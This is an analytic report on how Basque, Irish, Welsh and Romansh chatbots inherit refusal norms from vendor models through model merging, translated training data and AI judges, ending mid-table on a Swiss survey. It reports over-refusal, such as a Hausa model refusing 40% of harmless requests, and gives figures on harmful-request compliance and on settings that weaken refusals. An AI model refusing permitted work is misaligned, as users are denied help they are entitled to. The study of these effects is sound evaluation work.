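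The method can't separate useful skills from refusals. ΔW contains everything that Meta changed between its base and instruct models, including how to summarise a letter and when to decline a request, and the team adds all of it in the same proportion.

Sarasua and colleagues compared the combined model with the unadapted Llama 3.1 Instruct and two models they trained on Basque translations of machine-generated examples, mixed with some of the English originals. One of these two started from Llama Instruct and the other from the Basque-adapted base model. For the safety test, a native speaker translated 100 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. Native speakers judged the Basque answers and GPT-4o judged the English ones. Each figure below is the percentage of answers that passed.

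| 8B model | Follows instructions, Basque | Good Basque | Safe, Basque | Safe, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, unadapted | 15 | 37 | 7 | 94 |
| Llama Instruct, trained on translated examples | 45 | 58 | 23 | 90 |
| Basque-adapted base, trained on translated examples | 42 | 76 | 5 | 15 |
| Basque-adapted base plus Meta's changes | 69 | 79 | 55 | 94 |

The combined model did best on every Basque measure. With 100 test prompts, the gap between 55% and 23% is much too large to be chance. The most informative comparison is between the two models built on the Basque-adapted base. Both wrote good Basque, but the one trained on translated examples gave safe answers to only 5% of harmful requests in Basque, against 55% for the one with Meta's changes. This is stronger evidence than HiTZ's that a small-language model's refusals come largely from the vendor.

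The same unadapted model, the 8B Llama 3.1 Instruct, gave only 7% safe answers in Orai's test but only 8% unsafe ones in HiTZ's. Differences in scoring probably explain most of this gap. Orai's guidelines had a third label, "unassessable", for incoherent or irrelevant answers, so these didn't count as safe. HiTZ presumably didn't count such answers as unsafe. Orai was also stricter about answers that refused but still gave a useful hint, which it counted as unsafe.

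For the same reason, Orai's 55% doesn't mean that the combined model helped with the other 45% of harmful requests. Some of those answers may have been gibberish, and Sarasua and colleagues don't report how many. Part of the improvement from 7% to 55% may have come from the model learning enough Basque to refuse in a full sentence.

Results were similar in Welsh and Swahili. In Welsh, the share of safe answers rose from 21% to 86%, and the share of instructions followed correctly from 11% to 73%. In Swahili, the share of safe answers rose from 26% to 79%. In both cases, the share of safe answers in English stayed at about 95%. These tests were weaker because no native speakers took part. Google Translate produced the prompts and GPT-4o judged the answers. In Basque, where the team used both kinds of judge, GPT-4o scored all four models higher than native speakers did. It gave the combined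 model 62%, while native speakers gave it 55%. The Welsh and Swahili figures may be too high by a similar amount, but most of the gain would remain after correcting for this.

The choice of vendor also seems to matter. Sarasua and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 85% of the combined model's Basque answers safe, against 62% for the Llama version, which is about four times as large. A ministry choosing between the two would also be choosing between Google's refusals and Meta's, perhaps without knowing it.

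### A technical setting that changes the norms

A team that uses this method has to choose a value for α. Sarasua and colleagues found that the model followed instructions best with α at 1 but wrote better Basque at 0.6, where 88% of its answers passed the language test, compared with 79% at 1. A language academy might well prefer 0.6. But that setting also adds only 60% of the changes that carry Meta's refusals. Sarasua and colleagues reported no safety scores for values below 1, so lowering α to improve the grammar would weaken the model's refusals by an unknown amount.

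The English text in the continued pretraining matters too. Orai's usual mix was 80% Basque and 20% English. When the team used Basque alone and then added Meta's changes, safe answers rose from 62% to 72% in Basque but fell from 94% to 72% in English. The model could also barely follow English instructions, so some of the English drop may come from incoherent answers rather than compliance. Orai didn't test refusals in Spanish, which many Basque speakers would switch to instead of English.

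*Merge and Conquer*, a HiTZ study (Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues, 2026), tested several other formulas for combining models in Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, with starting models from Meta and Alibaba. In Basque, one 8B Qwen model followed between 28% and 61% of instructions correctly, depending on the formula. Refusals come from the same stage of the vendor's training as instruction-following, so they may vary as much. The study did not measure refusals; its benchmarks cover language, knowledge, translation and instruction-following.

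One purpose of that work is to train a model in Basque once and then combine it with each new instruct model the vendor releases from the same base. This would save a small team a lot of money. It would also bring in any change the vendor had made to its refusals since the last release, without anyone in the Basque Country having to approve it.

*BYOL* (2026), a study of adding languages to existing models, found that combining models helped its adapted models keep the behaviour on bias and toxicity that their makers had trained in English. It cautions that this method alone is unlikely to guarantee safety in many languages, and recommends new safety data from each language community, reflecting local norms.

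### Whether a team can avoid the vendor's norms

Starting from a base model doesn't reliably keep out a vendor's refusals. HiTZ's model built on the base version gave unsafe answers to only 5 of the 25 harmful prompts in English, although it had no safety training. It probably picked up some of Meta's caution from the training examples that Llama Instruct had generated. In Orai's test, the equivalent model gave safe answers to only 15% of harmful English requests. The prompts and the scoring differed, but the gap is so wide that the content of the examples probably matters a great deal. A team that starts from the base version may therefore get many of the vendor's refusals or almost none, and it won't know which until it tests the model.

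Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* that several developers publish only a chat version of their models, and that Microsoft withheld the base versions of Phi-3 and Phi-4 for safety reasons. Without a base model, nobody can start from one or calculate ΔW. They instead train the chat model directly on text in the new language, then blend the result with the original chat model to restore some of what it forgot. This method needs no base model, but it is designed to preserve the behaviour the vendor trained into the chat model.

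A team can choose a different vendor. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted two base models to Estonian, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Swiss public model Apertus. They trained both to follow instructions and then added the changes from each maker's own instruct model, much as Orai did. Each version therefore took over behaviour chosen by its original maker, either Meta or a Swiss public project. Llama was weaker in Estonian at the start but produced the better Estonian model. The evaluation results, which again favoured the American company's model, covered Estonian ability, instruction-following and losses in English, but not refusals.

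Writing one's own refusals is possible but difficult. Lemofouet and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 3,000 Hausa examples of harmful requests with suitable answers, which they translated from an English dataset and corrected by hand. The model's refusals became more fluent, but it also refused 40% of harmless requests. Adding 7,000 uncorrected machine translations reduced that to about 25%, which is still far too high for a public service.

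*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports better results from a larger, template-based set of safety examples, which reduced unsafe answers whether training began from a base model or an instruct model. A Google model wrote the answers in that set and an OpenAI model checked them. A team that used the set would replace one vendor's norms with a blend of Google's and OpenAI's, unless it rewrote the answers itself.

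### What a public body could ask for

In the documented Basque and Estonian cases, researchers chose the starting model and judged their training recipes mainly by the quality of the results. That is reasonable for research, and their funders don't appear to have asked for anything else. A government that plans to offer a model to the public could ask for a little more before the team commits to a starting model.

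The team could give each candidate starting model the same harmful and harmless requests, in the local language and in English, and repeat the test after adaptation. About 100 harmful prompts would usually be enough to detect differences as large as the ones HiTZ found, whereas 25 were too few. The annotators should mark incoherent answers separately, so that incoherent Basque isn't counted as a refusal. If the team combines models, it should report the refusal results for the value of α it uses.

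HiTZ has begun to build material for better tests. Its *Safety* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists three datasets, with 250, 720 and about 15,000 entries. If the 24% violation rate had come from 250 harmful prompts, its confidence interval would have been about 19% to 30% instead of 12% to 43%.

The public should also be able to find out where the refusals come from. *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2*, the description of a later version of the model, presents the careful selection of Basque training text as the measure against harmful content. But in HiTZ's own experiment, the 8B models with violation rates of 24% and 44% were trained on the same Basque text. They differed in whether the starting model already had Meta's instruct training. A Basque speaker who wants to know why Latxa refused a question needs to be told this, and whether the version they used started from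 Llama or Qwen.

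## Translated and machine-written training data

A chatbot's norms can also come from the examples used in its instruction tuning. A team that is short of examples can ask a commercial model to write some or to translate existing English ones. The answers in these examples contain decisions about what to refuse and how to talk to a user. Teams working on Irish, Basque and Welsh have checked closely whether the language is correct, but have examined the content of the answers much less.

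### How a teacher model passes on its norms

During instruction tuning, a program adjusts the model so that each example answer becomes more likely. The quantity it reduces is

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the answer | request and answer so far)

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the token that comes next in the example. Developers often calculate the loss on the answers alone. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, did so for a British model with added Welsh, so the model learned to write answers and not to predict requests. The influence therefore lies with whoever writes the answers.

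The formula does not depend on why a token is there. Suppose someone asks in Irish how people used to make poitín, a spirit long distilled illegally at home. If the teacher model declines, or begins with three sentences on the dangers of alcohol, the new model is trained to imitate that refusal or warning. A native speaker who checks only the grammar will pass it. After enough such examples, the new model is likely to respond the same way to similar questions that are not in the data.

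A teacher model that writes answers passes on its own habits. If it only translates, it mostly passes on the original author's habits, though it still chooses the level of formality and may soften a passage or refuse to translate it. In some datasets, one company's model writes an answer in English and another company's model translates it into Welsh.

A wrong name is the easiest sign of this copying to spot. Drayson notes that adapted models frequently claim an identity picked up from the starting model, earlier instruction tuning or a teacher. A model that learned from its examples to say Google made it probably learned other habits from them too. Refusals are less certain to carry over, because the examples may contain hardly any. That could be why the Latxa and Orai models built on Llama's base version differed so much in their refusals.

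### Qomhrá's better and worse answers

Researchers in Dublin, Cork and Belfast built Qomhrá, a model for Irish and English with 8 billion parameters. Their funding came from the Irish government department responsible for the Gaeltacht (the Irish-speaking areas), the National Lottery and Research Ireland. They trained the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on about 3.3 billion characters of text, a quarter of it English (McInerney, Tran and colleagues, *Qomhrá*, 2026). Openly licensed examples in Irish were too scarce to turn it into a chatbot, so they looked for another model to generate them.

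The team compared six models, a flagship and a cheaper model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave each model Irish text from the Dáil (the lower house of parliament) and Wikipedia, and had it write a request and an answer based on the text. A native speaker of Ulster Irish and a second-language speaker each made 120 judgements. The team turned these into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength s so that the chance of i beating j is s_i / (s_i + s_j). Six models make 15 pairings, so each person judged each pairing about eight times if all came up equally often.

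The native speaker and the second-language speaker both ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first but agreed on little else. Claude 4 Sonnet came second in the native speaker's ranking and last in the other. Three language models acting as judges preferred GPT-5. The team went with the human judgement, which seems right, but the comparison was about the quality of the Irish, so a teacher model that wrote excellent Irish but refused too many requests could have won.

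Gemini then translated Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 English requests and answers written by employees of the American company Databricks. Gemini only translated the text, so Databricks staff mostly decided what to answer. The translated examples taught Qomhrá to answer questions and to stop when it had finished, but its Irish got worse. The team measured this with BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference version. After they removed surplus text that distorted the results, Qomhrá's score for translating English into Irish fell from about 22 before instruction tuning to about 8 after it.

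HiTZ had relied on Basque speakers for preference data, but the Qomhrá team had Gemini produce both sides of each comparison. They took about 1,000 English requests and answers from the LIMA collection and told Gemini to translate each request once and each answer twice. They asked for a better version that was a "natural, direct and fluent translation" and a worse one that was "unhelpful, not idiomatic, inaccurate, awkward", with a very high contrast between the two in the quality of the Irish.

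The better answer therefore keeps the content of the English original. If the original was a refusal, the preferred answer is a fluent refusal, and no Irish speaker gets to say that the question deserved a reply. The word "unhelpful" may have the opposite effect, because Gemini could make an answer unhelpful by dodging the question, and a model trained on such pairs would learn to refuse less. The team was trying to teach good Irish and probably intended neither effect.

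The pairs suit a method called direct preference optimisation, which reduces

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before preference training, the constant β scales the comparison, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. The formula doesn't include the reason for the preference, so the model can learn from any difference between the two answers, such as a spelling mistake or a refusal.

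In an earlier version of the paper, McInerney, Tran and colleagues (2025) report that the native speaker compared 91 of the pairs, in random order, and 90 times chose the answer Gemini had generated as the better one. They take this to suggest that all 1,000 pairs match native speakers' preferences. The result supports only the narrower claim that Gemini can write bad Irish on request and a native speaker can recognise it. If both answers were in good Irish and differed only in helpfulness, agreement might be much lower.

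The team acknowledges that it had only one native speaker, of one dialect, and that it didn't evaluate cultural alignment. It partly blames the scarcity of native speakers, estimating that there are about 72,000, but that is enough to find ten reviewers. Time and money were probably the tighter limits. Qomhrá itself has not gone through preference training. The team published the preference pairs for future use, and another team could train on them without checking them further.

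McInerney and colleagues present Qomhrá as a way to rely less on proprietary models and to keep the Irish-language community in control of adapting it. Anyone can download the model and retrain it for non-commercial purposes. But the Irish in its example answers came from one of those proprietary models, and the team did not test which requests Qomhrá refuses.

### UCCIX and Llama-eus

UCCIX, the earlier Irish model, is harder to trace. Tran and colleagues list the sources of their Irish text with character counts, but they don't name the examples they used for instruction tuning. They started from Llama 2-13B rather than its chat version, so those examples presumably determine much of what UCCIX refuses. Native speakers wrote 60 quiz questions about Ireland. They also corrected a chatbot test that Google's software had translated into Irish, and GPT-4 scored the answers. Tran and colleagues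 don't report that Irish speakers checked the instruction-tuning examples.

Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2025) describe in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* how they built Llama-eus, a Basque model, at Orai with some funding from the provincial council of Gipuzkoa. For instruction tuning, they machine-translated two English collections into Basque: No Robots, with 9,500 examples curated by people, and SlimOrca, with about 518,000 written by GPT-4. A native speaker judged the answers that models trained on each collection gave to 100 Basque requests. The model trained on No Robots got 52% wrong and the one trained on SlimOrca 36%, even though the test requests came from No Robots.

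The machine-written collection was more than 50 times as large and worked better, which helps explain why teams use teacher models so much. The team kept the SlimOrca version, and with it whatever standards GPT-4's answers reflected.

For preference training, they translated 61,135 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection in which various models wrote the answers and GPT-4 rated them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Correct answers rose from 23% to 30%, which could be luck with only 100 requests. None of the four criteria is about avoiding harm. GPT-4 had also made its ratings before anyone translated the answers, so "better" in this Basque dataset means better in English according to an OpenAI model. (Apertus also relied on machine judgement, though partly with a written charter to judge by.)

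The Basque speaker's scoring wouldn't have revealed much about refusals either. An answer was wrong if it didn't do what was asked, so even a justified refusal would presumably have counted against the model. Corral and colleagues do warn that Llama-eus may show negative biases towards minorities. They say they plan to correct the biases they have identified, and recommend using the model only in controlled settings and after analysing possible harm.

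### Thirty million translated entries in Welsh

UK-LLM worked on a far larger scale. According to Bangor University, the team further trained two NVIDIA models, Llama Nemotron Super and Nemotron Nano, on Welsh. Llama Nemotron Super is itself an adaptation of Meta's Llama. To get enough data, the team used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to translate more than 30 million entries of NVIDIA's open training data. A refusal by the Welsh model could therefore originate with Meta, NVIDIA or whoever wrote a translated entry, and its Welsh wording may come from OpenAI's or DeepSeek's model.

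Welsh has a familiar *ti* and a more formal *chi* where English has only "you", so a translator from English has to choose between them. Unless the team's instructions specified which to use, the output of the two translating models determined how formally the assistant addresses its users. A team could specify the form with one line in the translation prompt, after asking some Welsh speakers which they prefer.

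Bangor's language technologists helped check the accuracy of the machine translations and of human-translated test data. They also assessed how the model handles difficult features of Welsh such as mutations, in which the first consonant of a word changes depending on the words around it. The university says it contributes cultural as well as linguistic expertise, but the checks it describes are about language. Its staff could have read only a small fraction of the data, since one person reading an entry a minute would need about 260 working years to get through 30 million entries.

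According to Gen AI Hub, UK-LLM aims for models that reflect British needs better than those trained mostly on American data, and its training data reflects local laws, which may well help a tenant in Wales who asks about an eviction. But most of the new Welsh data is translated from an American company's training set, and translating an answer into Welsh doesn't adapt its advice or refusals to Wales.

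### Jupiter-N

In April 2026 Locai Labs, a private company in London, released Jupiter-N, an adaptation of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. The company wanted to add Welsh and some knowledge of British culture, and to make the model better at using a computer. Drayson, one of the company's founders, describes the training data in full, so readers can work out who wrote what.

| Training data | Examples | Tokens (millions) | Source of the answers |
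|---|---|---|---|
| Computer terminal sessions | 30,000 | 595.9 | NVIDIA dataset |
| Welsh conversations | 20,000 | 35.9 | NVIDIA dataset, translated by Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 |
| Senedd proceedings | 19,600 | 7.2 | Professional translators |
| Welsh legislation | 17,900 | 2.6 | Professional translators |
| Instruction-following | 15,000 | 52.0 | NVIDIA dataset |
| General conversations | 8,200 | 13.3 | Nemotron 3 Super |
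| Long reasoning | 2,060 | 3.3 | Nemotron 3 Super |
| The model's identity | 2,000 | 0.2 | Nemotron 3 Super |
| British culture | 1,410 | 1.4 | Alibaba's Qwen 3, using CultureBank |

About two thirds of the examples came from NVIDIA's datasets or its model. Drayson mixed in much of this material to keep the model from forgetting its existing behaviour. When this method works well, the model will also keep more of the vendor's norms.

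The Senedd and legislation texts, which Bangor University publishes, are the most reliable Welsh in the mixture. Drayson turned them into translation exercises, which teach the model a formal register but not which requests to refuse. Drayson warns that the model may be weaker in colloquial Welsh.

The model could learn that from the Welsh conversations, whose content is NVIDIA's. The conversations were also very useful. In trials, a smaller model scored 29.25% on a Welsh knowledge test before any training, 30.75% after training with the public-sector texts, and 37.5% after training with the translated conversations. Other settings changed between the trials, so the comparison is rough.

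Before the translation, Drayson removed 64,157 conversations in which a model talked about its own identity, nearly a fifth of the total. Drayson reports neither a similar filter for refusals nor a count of them. If the identity filter searched for phrases such as "as an AI", it will have removed some refusals by accident, since many begin that way.

Locai Labs replaced the vendor's identity with its own, using 2,000 examples that cover the model's name, maker, abilities, limitations and values. NVIDIA's Nemotron generated the answers from instructions that described Jupiter-N and the company. Drayson left those instructions out of the training data so that Jupiter-N would give such answers without them. If a Welsh speaker asks Jupiter-N about its values, the reply will probably follow Locai Labs' description of itself, in wording learned from Nemotron.

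The cultural examples are fewer still, at 1.2% of the examples and 0.2% of the tokens. Their token share is so low because the terminal sessions are very long. If the training program cut those sessions off at its limit of 2,048 tokens, the cultural share of tokens was nearer 1%.

To write these examples, Qwen received a question, a description of the person asking, and notes from CultureBank, a database of social norms and everyday practices drawn from online communities. The prompt gave it the role of a British assistant advising on British culture and customs, and did not mention Wales. Notes on British customs are less likely to cover when to greet a stranger in Welsh than customs shared across Britain, such as queueing.

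Drayson states that no human evaluation has validated the cultural grounding. Locai Labs' public description of the model, *Jupiter-N-120B*, repeats this and adds that the Welsh output has not had extensive human review. It recommends such a review before anyone uses the model for legal or medical text.

Drayson ran one safety test, AgentHarm, which gives a model 110 malicious tasks, such as fraud and cyberattacks. The score is the share of tasks the model completes, so a lower score is better.

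| AgentHarm score | Jupiter-N | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| With reasoning | 53.8% | 55.4% |

The added training did no visible damage to safety. Drayson counts the result as an improvement, but with 110 tasks both gaps could easily be chance. Whoever runs the model can turn reasoning off with a single setting, and doing so raised Jupiter-N's score by almost 20 points, far more than the difference between the two models. The tasks are in English, so the scores don't show how Jupiter-N handles a harmful request in Welsh.

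There is no sign that public money or public computing time supported any of this work. Neither Drayson nor Locai Labs names a public funder. The UK Government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, published the month Jupiter-N was released, lists seven startups that were to receive investment or supercomputer time, including Cosine but not Locai Labs. Raconteur's *Locai Labs and Civo sign deal* also found no indication that the company would get money from that fund. Locai Labs had trained its previous model on a private company's cloud, according to Ori's *Powering UK's Sovereign AI* (2025). The final training run for Jupiter-N took just over nine hours on eight processors, which a small company can afford without a grant.

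The public sector supplied Welsh text, and it may also become a customer. Lagonsin (2026), in *Locai Labs launches on-premises AI appliance for UK*, reports that the government's Incubator for AI is trialling a Locai Labs machine that runs AI models inside an organisation's own network. The company's assistant, GB1, runs Jupiter-N on one of these machines, but the first model the company ships with them is for coding, so the trial may not involve Jupiter-N. As in Iceland, public bodies helped a company's model learn their language and got no say in its norms in return.

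### Checks a funder can require

A funder could ask for a list of every model that wrote, translated, filtered or judged the training data, with its version and the prompt it received. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) provides part of this information by listing its datasets by name and size. One is an NVIDIA safety dataset that makes up less than 0.01% of the instruction data. A reader can look it up and see what it teaches a model to refuse. Even such a small share can matter, as the over-refusal of the Hausa model showed. But readers can't tell from a dataset's name which model wrote its answers, so the funder's list should trace them to their original author.

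The team could also count the refusals in its data, by subject, before and after translation. A search for stock phrases would find many of them. A language model could look for the rest, and people could check a sample. Drayson's identity filter shows that a small team can search hundreds of thousands of conversations for one kind of content. A count near zero would mean refusals have to come from the starting model or a later stage of training. If the count falls sharply in translation, the translating model has probably softened or garbled some refusals.

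Native speakers should then review a sample for content as well as grammar. If refusals make up 1% of a dataset, 400 random examples will include only about four, so a better sample might have 200 refusals and 200 answers on contested subjects. For each one, the reviewers would correct the language and say whether the model should have answered and whether the tone is right for their community. At three minutes an example, that would take each reviewer 20 hours, so even a modest grant could pay for several people with different dialects and opinions. The funder should also require the team to rewrite or remove the examples the reviewers reject, so that the model doesn't learn from them.

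## Writing down the values: the Swiss AI Charter

The developers of Apertus, the Swiss public model that covers Romansh, wrote down how it should behave before they trained it to answer questions. The Swiss Confederation funded the work, according to USI's *Apertus* (2025). *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that the launch of Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer, triggered the project, and that the team also wanted to keep control over AI systems in Switzerland.

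The team set out the values for Apertus in the Swiss AI Charter, whose first version dates from August 2025. Because the team trained Apertus from scratch, it did not start with refusals that a vendor had trained into an earlier model. But the team then used models from Meta and Alibaba to teach Apertus what the Charter means in practice.

### The text and its authors

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the technical report on the first version of Apertus, includes the full Charter. It says that "we" developed the Charter and names no individual drafters. Its list of contributions has headings for pretraining, data, post-training, evaluation and infrastructure, but none for the Charter. Two of the project's advisers came from Vischer, a Swiss law firm, though the report doesn't connect them with the text. As far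 as the record shows, the people who built the model also wrote the Charter.

Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, acknowledges in the slides *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that the Charter reflects "our current view on how AI models ought to behave." Schlag also warns against relying on foreign AI because whoever trains a model decides its values and refusals, though a Swiss team training a model makes those decisions too.

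The Charter's 11 articles contain 68 numbered clauses and take up a little over two pages. They cover the quality of answers, evidence and reasoning, respectful communication, preventing harm, conflicts between values, the limits of professional advice, collective decision-making, personal autonomy, long-term effects, human control, and honesty about being an AI.

The team lists the constitutional values behind the text as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity, and also mentions direct democracy and privacy. The Charter doesn't cite any article of the Swiss constitution or mention Switzerland after the preamble. The Swiss influence is clearest in Article 7, under which the model should seek consensus instead of winner-take-all outcomes, prefer local and decentralised solutions, and favour careful steps over abrupt change. Most of the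 other articles would also suit an American company's document.

Article 4, on preventing harm, states that "harmful requests must be refused," including requests involving violence or illegal activity, "even if they sound legitimate." Applying this rule requires someone to decide which requests are harmful, though few people would object to the rule itself.

Assisted dying is an example of how much the Charter leaves open to interpretation. Swiss law allows a person to help with a suicide as long as the helper has no selfish motive, and several Swiss organisations offer such help. Suppose a seriously ill person asks Apertus how to join one. Under Clause 4.4, the model should give warnings and direct people to professional help when there are signs of self-harm. Under Clause 8.1, it should respect autonomy and avoid paternalism. Under Article 5, it should be open about such conflicts, but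 also presume against actions that can't be undone. The Charter could support either a full answer or a refusal with a helpline number. It doesn't mention assisted dying, so the model's answer depends on who applied the text during training, and how.

### Sorting the prompts

Only 226 of the roughly 4.2 million examples used in instruction tuning were questions and answers based on the Charter. NVIDIA's chat and safety examples outnumbered them by about 200 to one.

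Hernández-Cano and colleagues used the charter mainly in preference training. They took most of their prompts from a collection by the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B label them as ordinary or controversial by rating each from 0 to 3 according to how much a person's ideology would affect the answer. Qwen's instructions included a question about the capital of France as an example of a 0 and one about whether parents may withdraw their children from parts of the curriculum as an example of a 3.

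After adding controversial prompts from two other collections, the team had 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 ordinary ones. It used the Charter to score only the answers to the controversial prompts, which were about 16% of the total.

The sorting was rather unreliable. Volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL provided 800 labels as a check, and Qwen matched them 73% of the time. Two volunteers gave the same label in only 66% of cases, so a better classifier would not have solved the problem. Whether a question is controversial is partly a matter of opinion, and people in Zurich and Lausanne may not share the opinions of people in a Romansh-speaking valley.

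The instructions also asked about ideology, not danger. Some harmful requests still ended up among the controversial prompts, such as one to flood forums with misleading claims about vaccines. But a request for help breaking into a car isn't obviously ideological. If Qwen labelled it ordinary, the team scored the answers without the article on preventing harm, although a Qwen model in a role based on the Charter wrote one of those answers.

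### Scoring the answers

Five models from Meta and Alibaba answered the prompts, and Apertus wrote ten answers to each. On controversial subjects, the outside models answered as various invented people and in a role based on the Charter. This gave the judge a wide range of opinions to choose from.

For ordinary prompts, the team scored answers with a *reward model*, a model trained to rate an answer's quality with a single number. The Chinese company Skywork had made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 26 million comparisons selected by people and AI. Skywork's data therefore determined which answers to these prompts counted as better.

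For controversial prompts, Qwen3-32B received the whole Charter, the question and one answer at a time, and rated the answer from 1 to 9. Instead of using only Qwen's top choice, the team averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each one. If Qwen gave 6 a probability of 20%, 7 a probability of 50% and 8 a probability of 30%, the score would be 7.1. Qwen then compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them more precisely.

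The team had numbered the Charter's clauses so that the judge, Qwen, could base its ratings on particular ones. But the prompt told Qwen not to think or explain, and to reply with only a numerical rating, so nobody can look up which clause lowered the rating of an answer about assisted dying, or whether Qwen used the clause on autonomy.

To test the judge, the team had Qwen take a good answer and make it worse step by step, adding wrong facts, contradictions, typos or irrelevant material. A good judge should score each version lower than the one before. This shows whether Qwen can recognise poor answers, but not whether it weighs autonomy against safety as Swiss people would, because the worse versions differed in quality and not in values. A more relevant test would give Swiss readers two competent answers to a hard question and compare their choices with Qwen's.

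### Training with QRPO

The team trained Apertus on these scores with quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO). A raw score is hard to use because a 7 may be excellent for one question and mediocre for another. QRPO replaces it with a *quantile reward*, which measures how an answer compares with the model's own attempts at the same question:

q = (reference answers that score no higher than this answer) / (all reference answers)

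The reference answers are the ten that Apertus wrote before preference training. Training then reduces

loss = ( q − β · log Z − β · log( p(answer) / p₀(answer) ) )², where Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1)

As in direct preference optimisation, p is the answer's current probability and p₀ is its probability before preference training. The parameter β controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. The loss is zero when p/p₀ equals e^(q/β) / Z, so each value of q sets a target for how much more or less likely the answer should become.

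As an invented example, suppose Qwen scores Apertus's ten answers to the assisted-dying question at 4.1, 4.6, 5.0, 5.3, 5.7, 6.0, 6.4, 6.8, 7.1 and 7.5. A Llama answer that scores 7.9 ranks above all ten, so its q is 1. A Llama answer that scores 4.3 ranks above only one, so its q is 0.1.

The team divided β by the length of the answer, which gave an average of about 0.03, the value for an answer of roughly 170 tokens. At that value, the training target is to make each token of the answer scoring 7.9 about 2% more likely on average, and each token of the answer scoring 4.3 about 15% less likely. The break-even point is a q of about 0.9, so an answer that beats seven of the ten references, which most people would call fairly good, becomes less likely.

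The judge's choice of the top answers therefore matters a great deal. If Qwen ranks cautious answers on assisted dying slightly higher than others, they will fill the top places and the training will discourage most of the rest. Any answer that beats all the references also gets the full reward, even if every available answer departs from the Charter.

For ordinary prompts, the team chose one answer that outscored everything Apertus had written and one from near the bottom of the scores. The better answer therefore had to come from a Meta or Alibaba model, so Apertus learned from vendors' answers even though it didn't start from a vendor's model.

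### Vendors' models as interpreters

| Task | Model used | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| Sort prompts into ordinary and controversial | Qwen3-32B | Alibaba |
| Write answers for scoring | Two Llama models, three Qwen models and Apertus | Meta, Alibaba and the Swiss team |
| Score answers to ordinary prompts | A reward model adapted from Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork, using Meta's model |
| Score answers to controversial prompts by the Charter | Qwen3-32B | Alibaba |
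| Derive safety tests from the article on harm | Qwen3-32B | Alibaba |

According to Schlag's slides, the team trained Apertus's behaviour "without direct human feedback." Researchers chose the models, wrote their instructions and checked samples, but no Swiss person decided which of two answers on a contested subject was better. HiTZ, by contrast, asked roughly 1,680 Basque speakers to compare answers, but it had no charter for them to apply.

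This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't make the Charter useless. A vendor's model probably has less influence when it applies a Swiss text than when a team copies its refusals without reading them. Qwen had to score answers against the Charter's clauses on consensus and local decisions, which Alibaba didn't write. The influence is also easier to measure, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues published the Charter and the judge's instructions. Another team could give the same answers to a different judge and count how often the winner changes. Questions about Chinese politics would be a good place to start, since Chinese rules on political content apply to Alibaba.

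Money and time probably explain the choice of an AI judge. Reading one answer to each of the 72,698 controversial prompts, at a minute apiece, would have taken people about 1,200 hours, and each prompt had more than ten answers. But Swiss readers could have judged a few hundred hard cases, and their disagreements with the AI judge would have shown where the Charter needed clearer wording.

### The recommended system prompt

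Hernández-Cano and colleagues also recommend a system prompt for anyone who runs Apertus as a chatbot. It summarises the Charter in short instructions and adds a section on Switzerland. The model should emphasise consensus and federalism, respect the country's linguistic diversity, and write German with "ss" instead of "ß", as the Swiss do.

The summary is shorter than the Charter and sometimes blunter. It repeats that the model should refuse harmful requests even if they seem legitimate, but it omits the Charter's explicit warning against paternalistic interventions. It keeps the more general instructions to support people in making their own decisions and to maintain a boundary between assistance and overreach. Without the warning, the model could be more likely to refuse requests about assisted dying. An operator who disagrees with the prompt can rewrite it in minutes, but leaving it out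 removes the Swiss section entirely.

The prompt also describes Apertus as having strong support for Romansh. Article 11 of the Charter requires the model to describe its abilities without exaggeration. In *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), bilingual annotators rated translations from German into Sursilvan, one of the main written varieties of Romansh. The smaller version of the first Apertus averaged 52 out of 100. The models tested from other companies and projects scored below 4, but a Romansh speaker might still not call support at the level of 52 strong. The new version of Apertus scored 77.

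### What the survey measured

To find out whether the public agreed with the Charter, the team surveyed Swiss residents recruited through ETH Zurich's Decision Sciences Lab and Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Respondents read each article in full and said whether chatbots should follow it, on a scale from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not" with a neutral midpoint. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3% and conclude that the Charter captures shared Swiss values.

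The 97.3% leaves out everyone who chose the neutral option. The agreement rate for an article is

agreement = yes / (yes + no)

For Article 6, on professional advice, 88.1% of answers were yes (26.3% "probably yes" and 61.8% "definitely yes"), 5.9% were some form of no, and 6.0% were neutral. Excluding neutral answers, agreement should be 88.1 / 94.0, or 93.7%, but the report gives 92.6%. The table below repeats the calculation, in percentages, for some other articles and for the average of all 11.

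| Article | Yes | Neutral | No | Agreement, as printed | Agreement, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Preventing harm | 97.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
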